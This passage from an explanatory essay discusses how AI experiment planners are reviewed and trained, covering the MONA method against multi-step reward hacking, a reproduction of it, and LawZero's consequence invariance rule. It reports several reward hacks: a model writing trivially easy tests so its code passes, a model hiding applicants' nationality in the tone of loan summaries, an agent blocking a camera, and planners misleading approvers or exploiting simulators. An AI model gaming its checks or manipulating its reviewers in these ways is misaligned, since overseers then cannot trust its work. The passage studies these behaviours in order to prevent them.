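Random assignment would avoid the practice problem in the egg-cooking study. Including a few greedy proposals with similar flaws would show whether lookahead proposals are especially hard to review or whether people miss flaws in both kinds. Half of each group could record a verdict before seeing the system's recommendation, to test whether that reduces unthinking agreement. The researchers should also record how long each review takes and whether the participant can name the flaw.

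The study would have to report the approval rates for both sound and flawed proposals as its main results. Suppose a written reason raises approvals of sound proposals from 50% to 80% and approvals of flawed ones from 30% to 60%. The gap between the two rates stays at 20 percentage points, so by this measure the reviewers are no better at telling the proposals apart. But the laboratory still learns more. If half the proposals are sound, and a sound plan gains 0.781 bits more than the greedy choice while a flawed plan gains 0.219 bits less, the average benefit per proposal rises from 0.162 to 0.247 bits. Approving every proposal would raise it to 0.281 bits.

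A study that measured only the information gained would therefore favour whatever made reviewers most likely to approve proposals. Its results would be a poor guide for a laboratory where flawed proposals are common or dangerous. If nine proposals in ten were flawed, approving everything would yield an average of 0.119 fewer bits per proposal than always making the greedy choice.

The study would have to be larger than most tests with experts. Each group would need about 170 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approvals of flawed proposals from 60% to 45%. Judgements by the same person tend to be similar, and if the correlation between them is 0.1, each group would need about 37 reviewers, for a total of about 150. This compares with the four battery researchers, the two fusion experts, and the six chemical engineering postgraduates who tested a reactor-design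 system in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024).

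## Training systems to rely on the reviewer's judgement of future value

The checks described so far begin after a system has chosen an experiment. Developers can also use human judgement earlier, by training the system to value C, the calibration, only as much as a person expects it to help. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that does this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An approver, which can be a person or a model, scores each action during training. The approver may also be the reviewer, who later allows or refuses real experiments.

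The Google DeepMind team designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the high score depends on at least two steps and no single step is enough. C and M, the sensitive measurement, also fit this description, except that the laboratory wants the result. Training that rewards whole campaigns reinforces a useful calibration and a multi-step hack in the same way, because each starts with a step that leads to reward later.

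### Replacing later rewards with an estimate

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + expected value of Σ γ^(j − i) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ), summing over j = i + 1 to T

Here r is the reward, sᵢ is the situation at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Under MONA, the system learns to maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the approver's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The formula resembles the Bellman recursion but uses a person's estimate instead of the calculated continuation value.

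Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best plan if the approver's estimates are exactly right. They also prove that if the approval for an action is the value of letting some expert finish the task from there, the system does at least as well as the expert. This second result applies even to approvers who can't plan a whole campaign. Suppose the expert would never think of running C, the calibration, and would run D, the direct assay, twice, for 0.219 bits. Given a calibrated instrument, though, they would know to run M. They would therefore value C at 1 bit, and the system would learn to run C and then M.

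### What the system has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues use a definition from earlier work on causal diagrams, under which a system has an incentive to control a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. The system has this incentive for every variable on a causal path from its action to its reward.

Their theorem compares the two training methods at the moment the system takes action aᵢ. From here on, sᵢ stands for the situation that the action produces.

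| Training | Incentive to control | No incentive to control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | sᵢ to s_T and rᵢ to r_T | None of these |
| MONA | sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ | sᵢ₊₁ to s_T and rᵢ₊₁ to r_T |

With ordinary training, C can affect a later reward through the calibrated instrument and M, so the system has an incentive to influence every step along that path. MONA ends the path at the approval for C, which works only if the approver scores C without waiting for M's results.

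The difference matters for the committee with the scarce sample, which approved C by itself and then M, although it would have refused the whole plan. If ordinary training rewarded a planner for each approval, the planner could learn to request C in order to get M approved later. Under MONA, the later approval adds nothing to the reward for C, so training would not reward the planner for exploiting the committee's mistake, though the committee could still make it.

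### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the correct output, and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of these tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The model could therefore earn a high reward by writing correct tests that were too easy.

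Both training methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training credited the first step with the reward from the second. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times on 649 problems and checked the code with separate, better tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. That code was eight characters shorter than the correct code from the model trained with MONA, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016 points.

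The models trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the separate tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because Gemini could already solve such problems. Farquhar and colleagues had to tell it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe this affected what it learned.

In a second experiment, ordinary training led a model to hide loan applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries and then use that information to decide on the loans. A model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

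The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small simulated grid with two boxes and a hole. The system earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, so the intended behaviour earned a little under 1 point. A system that first pushed a box in front of the camera could get both boxes into the hole and earn almost 2 points.

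Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from how valuable each situation would be to a policy that behaved as intended, and in some runs they added random errors. They also varied the horizon, which is the number of steps over which the system optimised its reward. Longer horizons made the system more likely to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good results without hacking. In another test, a system that initially always blocked the camera stopped doing so when trained with MONA, which suggests that MONA does more than keep a system from discovering a hack.

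These results are encouraging, although the approval in the grid experiment came from a policy that already solved the task correctly. The programming experiment is closer to a real laboratory, because its approver missed the flaw that the system learned to exploit under ordinary training.

### A reproduction with a trained approver

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) repackaged the grid experiment and confirmed the original contrast from the team's released results. Heath then replaced the exact approval with a trained approver made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

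| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best trained approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Runs that did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because a system that rarely completes the task may not have learned enough to hack. Heath makes this point and adds that most settings had only one run. With longer training, the system might learn to do the task or to block the camera. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking, which an approver who couldn't recognise a hack would have trouble supplying.

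Heath suggests automated experimentation as one of several areas for further tests. A system rewarded for statistically significant results could learn to collect data selectively or stop as soon as the results look significant. An approver who scored experiments by their results would bring that incentive back, while one who only checked that the system followed a registered plan might restrict it too much for it to discover anything.

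### Applying MONA to the calibration

Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA on experimental design, so applying it in the laboratory is an extrapolation. Suppose the immediate reward is the information gained about the compound. C then earns 0 bits plus its approval, and D earns 0.119 bits plus its approval. If the approver correctly values a second run of D at 0.100 bits, D's total is 0.219 bits, and the system will learn to start with C only if C's approval exceeds that. An approver who believes that C will lead to either the full 1 bit or nothing needs to be only 22% confident that C will work.

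With ordinary training, the system would learn to run C because campaigns that start with C end with 1 bit, even if nobody understood why. With MONA, it learns to run C only if the approver can see how the calibration will help; otherwise, it learns to run D.

Developers could weaken this dependence by letting the system optimise over two steps. The reward from M would then count towards C directly, so the system could learn to calibrate without the approver's help, but it could also learn two-step hacks.

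MONA changes only what training rewards. A language model may already have learned from scientific papers to calibrate first, or it may have picked up an unwanted goal that it pursues even when training doesn't reward it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that a system trained with MONA will avoid multi-step hacks.

### What the approver may consult

An approver who can't judge C without help might consult a colleague, a forecast or a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues discuss six ways to produce approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe, with the laboratory as an example.

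| Basis for the approval | In the laboratory | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How the approver would finish the task | The approver would run M next | Excludes plans the approver couldn't carry out |
| How useful the action should be if the system continues | The approver expects M to need C | The approver may be wrong |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor | A research team or prediction market values C | The forecast may count a hack as success |
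| The outcome when the approver finishes the task | The approver runs M, in a simulator or for real | The system can steer the approver into completing a hack |
| The outcome when the system finishes in a simulator | The planner runs M in simulation | Most of MONA's protection is lost |
| The outcome when the system finishes for real | The planner runs M, and its reward counts towards C | Training is the same as before |

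They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It lets approvers support plans they could not have devised themselves.

Their position on forecasts is less clear. In one part of the paper, they allow high-effort approval to come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, or from entire research projects, mainly on the condition that approval does not use the actual outcome of the system's action. Later in the paper, they warn that traders might notice nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention that the reward came from a hack. The team has since taken the stricter view that an approver can't rely on a highly accurate simulator of the future, and gave a prediction market as an example of one.

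The stricter view makes more sense when the forecast is a single number. Suppose one way of running C disturbs the instrument that will later check the laboratory's answer, and the check then accepts any answer. In a market on whether the campaign will pass its check, this version of C would have a high price. An approver who used that price as the approval would train the system to disturb the instrument, even though neither the approver nor the system had seen an outcome.

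A forecast on a narrower question seems safer because it supplies one fact for an argument that the approver understands. If a market predicts whether the instrument will keep its setting until Tuesday, the approver still has to work out why that matters for M. The approver can test their understanding by trying to explain the score to a colleague without mentioning that the forecast was high.

### Simulations in training and in review

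The same concern applies to rollouts, the simulated campaigns that a reviewer can use to check C before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar method to produce approval in the loan experiment. A separate model, fixed during training, made a decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The system learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the other model's decisions followed the tone. MONA had removed the system's incentive to cooperate with its own later step, but the system could still exploit the model that replaced that step.

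This is a strong reason not to use rollouts as a training reward under MONA, but a much weaker objection to using them for a single review. Suppose a simulator scores 10 useless experiments out of 1,000 above every sound one. A planner that chose among the 1,000 without influence from the simulator would propose one of those 10 about 1% of the time, while a planner trained to maximise the simulated score would learn to propose one almost every time.

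Repeated review can become a form of training. If a planner submits a new proposal after each refusal, and each useless proposal has an independent 1% chance of fooling the simulator, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 useless proposals will pass. The reviewer should therefore know how many proposals came before the current one. Developers who later train the planner on the reviewer's decisions would also make the simulator part of the reward, even if they didn't intend to.

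Even without training, a lookahead planner's search can pick experiments because the simulator overestimates their value, so the reviewer still needs to repeat the comparison in a separate model.

A calculation by hand is also a kind of simulation, but it carries less of this risk. The approver can work out that C followed by M gives 1 bit and see that the gain comes from knowing whether the instrument inverts its signal. The approver would have to trust the total from a search through 13 million branches.

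### LawZero's rule against training on consequences

LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, has a related rule called consequence invariance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule for the Predictor, a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select versions of the Predictor based on what happens after people use its predictions. The training signal comes only from a fixed set of data and the prior.

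LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the reason with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and must predict the result. The player can make an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A predictor rewarded for how its forecasts turn out would have a similar incentive whenever those forecasts could influence events.

The rule also forbids less obvious kinds of feedback, such as comparing saved versions of the Predictor by their errors after deployment and keeping the best one. Developers may still record what happened as ordinary observations in a larger dataset and use that dataset for a later training run. A laboratory could do the same with its calibration records, noting in the next dataset that the instrument changed between C and M, without rewarding the Predictor based on whether the campaign succeeded.

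Under consequence invariance, the Predictor can still forecast consequences. A laboratory could ask it for the probability that the instrument will keep its setting until M, and a separate program could use the answer to compare C with D. Bengio and colleagues require such programs to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Consequence invariance therefore separates training from use, much as the distinction between using rollouts as a reward and using them as a check does.

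MONA trains a system to earn approval, whereas Bengio and colleagues count the pursuit of user approval among the sources of unwanted goals that their design should remove. MONA also produces a system that chooses actions, while LawZero's rule, consequence invariance, applies to one that estimates probabilities. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the data equally well, their system averages over both instead of seeking an experiment to decide between them. A laboratory would therefore need another component to propose C, such as the experiment generator in the earlier Scientist AI proposal. Fornasiere and colleagues would let a less trusted component generate ideas, as long as the neutral one evaluates them.

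Bengio and colleagues support their design with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. As a made-up example, if the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but measures neither. Its main reason for expecting a small C_bad is consequence invariance, because training then has no direct signal that favours harmful outcomes.

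The bound covers hidden, coordinated errors that lead to serious harm, but not mistakes caused by a lack of data, nor the safety of a larger system that uses the Predictor to choose actions. For both reasons, it would not cover a planner that wrongly recommends C because nobody has recorded how often the instrument changes.

### Good strategies that nobody understands

MONA also excludes some very good plans, because it limits a system to plans that make sense to the approver. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned to play it under MONA, because no human approver would have seen its value.

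Go has a perfectly specified reward, since the rules determine who has won. If a laboratory's reward were equally reliable, ordinary training would be the better choice. But when the score can be wrong, a high score for a strange plan may mean that the plan is excellent or that it exploits an error. Suppose that, of the plans an approver can't follow, one in ten is a hack and the others would each gain 0.781 bits more than the greedy choice. Excluding them all is worthwhile only if the average hack does at least as much harm as losing about 7 bits. That seems unlikely if a hack would only ruin a sample that the laboratory can replace, but the exclusion may well be worth the lost information if the experiment could injure someone.

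Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and to consider MONA earlier where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They said that training against a weak monitor can teach a system to hide its hacks, much as weak antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

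Asking the system for an explanation can sometimes keep an approver from rejecting a good plan. Someone who has never used the instrument might not approve C until the system explains that a high reading can mean opposite things. MONA allows such explanations, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations make it easier for the system to mislead the approver within a single step.

### Manipulation within a single step

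Under the theorem, the system still has an incentive to influence its current approval. In the programming experiment, for example, a model could still hack the second step alone by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A planner could similarly make a persuasive but false case for C.

Developers can reduce this risk through their choice of step size. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the approver can evaluate accurately. If the laboratory treated "calibrate, measure and report" as one step, a hack that used all three actions would count as a single-step hack, and MONA would not protect against it. If calibration (C) and measurement (M) are separate steps, the approver can examine each one, and the reward for M doesn't count towards C.

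The developers could also withhold the planner's explanation and give the approver only the proposed experiment and the laboratory's records. The planner would then have fewer ways to persuade the approver, but the approver would reject more good plans. A compromise is to let the planner name the later experiment and the enabling quantity, and have someone else supply the evidence. For example, the planner could list C as a requirement for M, and the technician could provide the maintenance log.

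### Short-sighted approvers

If an approver thinks only about the next result, C gets no approval and MONA reduces to the greedy rule. This may be a common problem, since the children and adults in Meder and colleagues' question games mostly looked only one answer ahead.

Random errors in approval do less damage than shared ones. If each score is independently off by about 0.5 bits, the average of 100 scores is off by only about 0.05 bits, which is small compared with C's lead of 0.781 bits over D. But if every approver overlooks M, collecting more scores only reinforces the choice of D.

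Before training begins, the laboratory could test its approvers on small made-up problems with known continuation values. This would not reward the planner for its own outcomes, because the problems and their answers would already exist. Approvers who undervalue calibrations could then practise on the same problems, listing possible follow-up experiments before giving a score.
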